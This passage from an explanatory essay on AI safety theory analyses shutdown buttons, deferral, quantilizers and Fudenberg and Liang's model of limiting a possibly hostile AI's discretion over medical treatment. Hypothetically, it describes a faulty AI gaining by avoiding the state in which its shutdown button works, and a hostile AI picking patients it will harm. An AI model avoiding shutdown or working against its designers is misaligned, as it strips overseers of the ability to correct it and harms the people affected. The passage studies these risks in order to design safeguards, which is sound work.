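Some people accept the conclusion but deny that it matters, because a system that has learned what people want better than they can explain it would serve them worse by obeying a mistaken instruction. This is right if the learning converges on the truth. But a shutdown option is meant for cases in which the learning has gone wrong, such as when every candidate reward function shares a blind spot.

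Another reply draws on Cohen and Hutter's agent, which never loses some of its uncertainty. It asks its mentor less and less often, but it keeps a version of its world-model in which a new event ends all reward, since only the event itself could refute that version. Its caution about unprecedented events therefore survives any amount of learning, unlike its caution about things that have already happened.

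Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the system's beliefs. If the designer hard-codes the system to shut down when told, the person can order B first and then order a shutdown. The person gets 1 when the system works and 0 when the sign is wrong, for an average of 0.9. This requires one small module to work, whereas the earlier theorems require the whole prior and reward function to be right.

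The advantage disappears if the system can avoid the state in which the button works. A faulty system expects to gain by doing so, and the expected value becomes negative again. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** The system then shuts down whenever it can, even when it is working properly, and the game is worth 0.
- **A reward for shutting down equal to what the system expects from continuing.** The result depends on tiny differences. If avoiding the button costs the system slightly more than it gains, the person can still get 0.9. If avoiding it brings a slight benefit, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's parts, the expected value is negative.

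Deferral has little effect on performance when people rarely need to intervene, but it works only while the system can't or won't avoid intervention. A more capable system has more ways to avoid it.

### What each gain costs when alignment is unknown

A designer can also give up performance gradually. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study how much discretion to give an AI that might be trying to help or to harm. The AI chooses which patients receive a treatment that is worth 1 to those it helps and −1 to those it harms. The designer knows what share of each patient group the treatment would help, and can fix the fraction of each group that the AI treats and limit how much the AI's data reveal about who would benefit.

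If the data may reveal everything, each unit of best-case gain comes with one unit of worst-case loss. Suppose the treatment would help a share $p$ of patients and harm the rest. When $p$ is below one half, treating nobody is worth 0. If the designer instead lets the AI choose a share $p$ of patients to treat, a helpful AI picks exactly those who benefit, which is worth $p$, and a hostile one picks only patients who are harmed, which is worth $-p$. When $p = 0.7$, treating everyone is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while letting the AI choose 70% of patients is worth between 0.1 and 0.7, so the designer stands to gain or lose 0.3. Treating a different fraction can change the size of the possible gain and loss but never improves the ratio between them.

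Limits on information can improve it. Fudenberg and Liang work through a group in which the treatment would help 4 patients in 9.

| Designer's choice | Best case | Worst case | Best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | |
| No limit on the data, AI chooses 4/9 of patients | 0.444 | −0.444 | 1 |
| Data can't single out patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefit, AI chooses 1/6 | 0.167 | −0.056 | 3 |

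With the limit, a helpful AI can still find patients who will certainly benefit, but a hostile AI can't find patients who will certainly be harmed. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would value the unlimited version at −0.11 and reject it, but would value the limited one at 0.03 and accept it. A designer who grows more concerned about the worst case should first withdraw the AI from groups in which the treatment almost always or almost never helps, and let it keep its discretion longest in groups where the chance of success is close to one half.

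Part of this result carries over to a shared blind spot. A cap on how much a system may do reduces both the possible harm and the possible benefit, while a limit on what it can do or know may reduce the harm by more. The one-for-one trade-off does not carry over, because Fudenberg and Liang's hostile AI deliberately works against the designer. A system that ignores company does no harm when company uses separate resources or rises along with nursing. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems and repeated decisions for later work.

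Their method also requires the designer to measure correctly whom the treatment helps. If the records list a patient as helped when the disease is gone, but omit that the patient can no longer work, the designer sets the limits with the same blind spot as the AI. Only the cap on the number treated would still reduce the unseen harm, since people who don't receive the treatment can't lose the ability to work because of it.

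### Which premises survive

A candidate set can protect a value that nobody has named, such as company, although the dilemma assumes otherwise. The quantilizer's set contains every reward function with a limited hidden cost under ordinary behaviour, and the pessimistic agent's set contains a bad outcome for every sufficiently simple event that has never happened.

It also treats widening the set and limiting optimisation as separate options, but Carey's result on quantilizers shows that they can be the same. A wider set allows a larger hidden cost $k$, which leads the designer to choose a larger $q$ and therefore weaker optimisation.

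Safeguards can lower the measured score but never raise it, because the system without them already maximises that score. They don't always give people less of what they want, as the care home example shows. The trade-off between safety and performance isn't fixed either. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, restricting the data gives the designer three times as much upside for each unit of risk. Deferral, questions and outside checks take up people's attention more than they reduce capability, though a check has to cover the value that every candidate reward function omits, and a person has to be able to enforce a stop.

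Some methods use past behaviour in place of a list of values. For these methods, Carey proves that if a policy gives any probability to an action that the reference behaviour never includes, some hidden reward consistent with that behaviour makes the loss unlimited. One example is a new treatment that no doctor has ever tried. To use it, the designer has to either learn something about its effects that past behaviour does not contain or give up the guarantee of limited loss.
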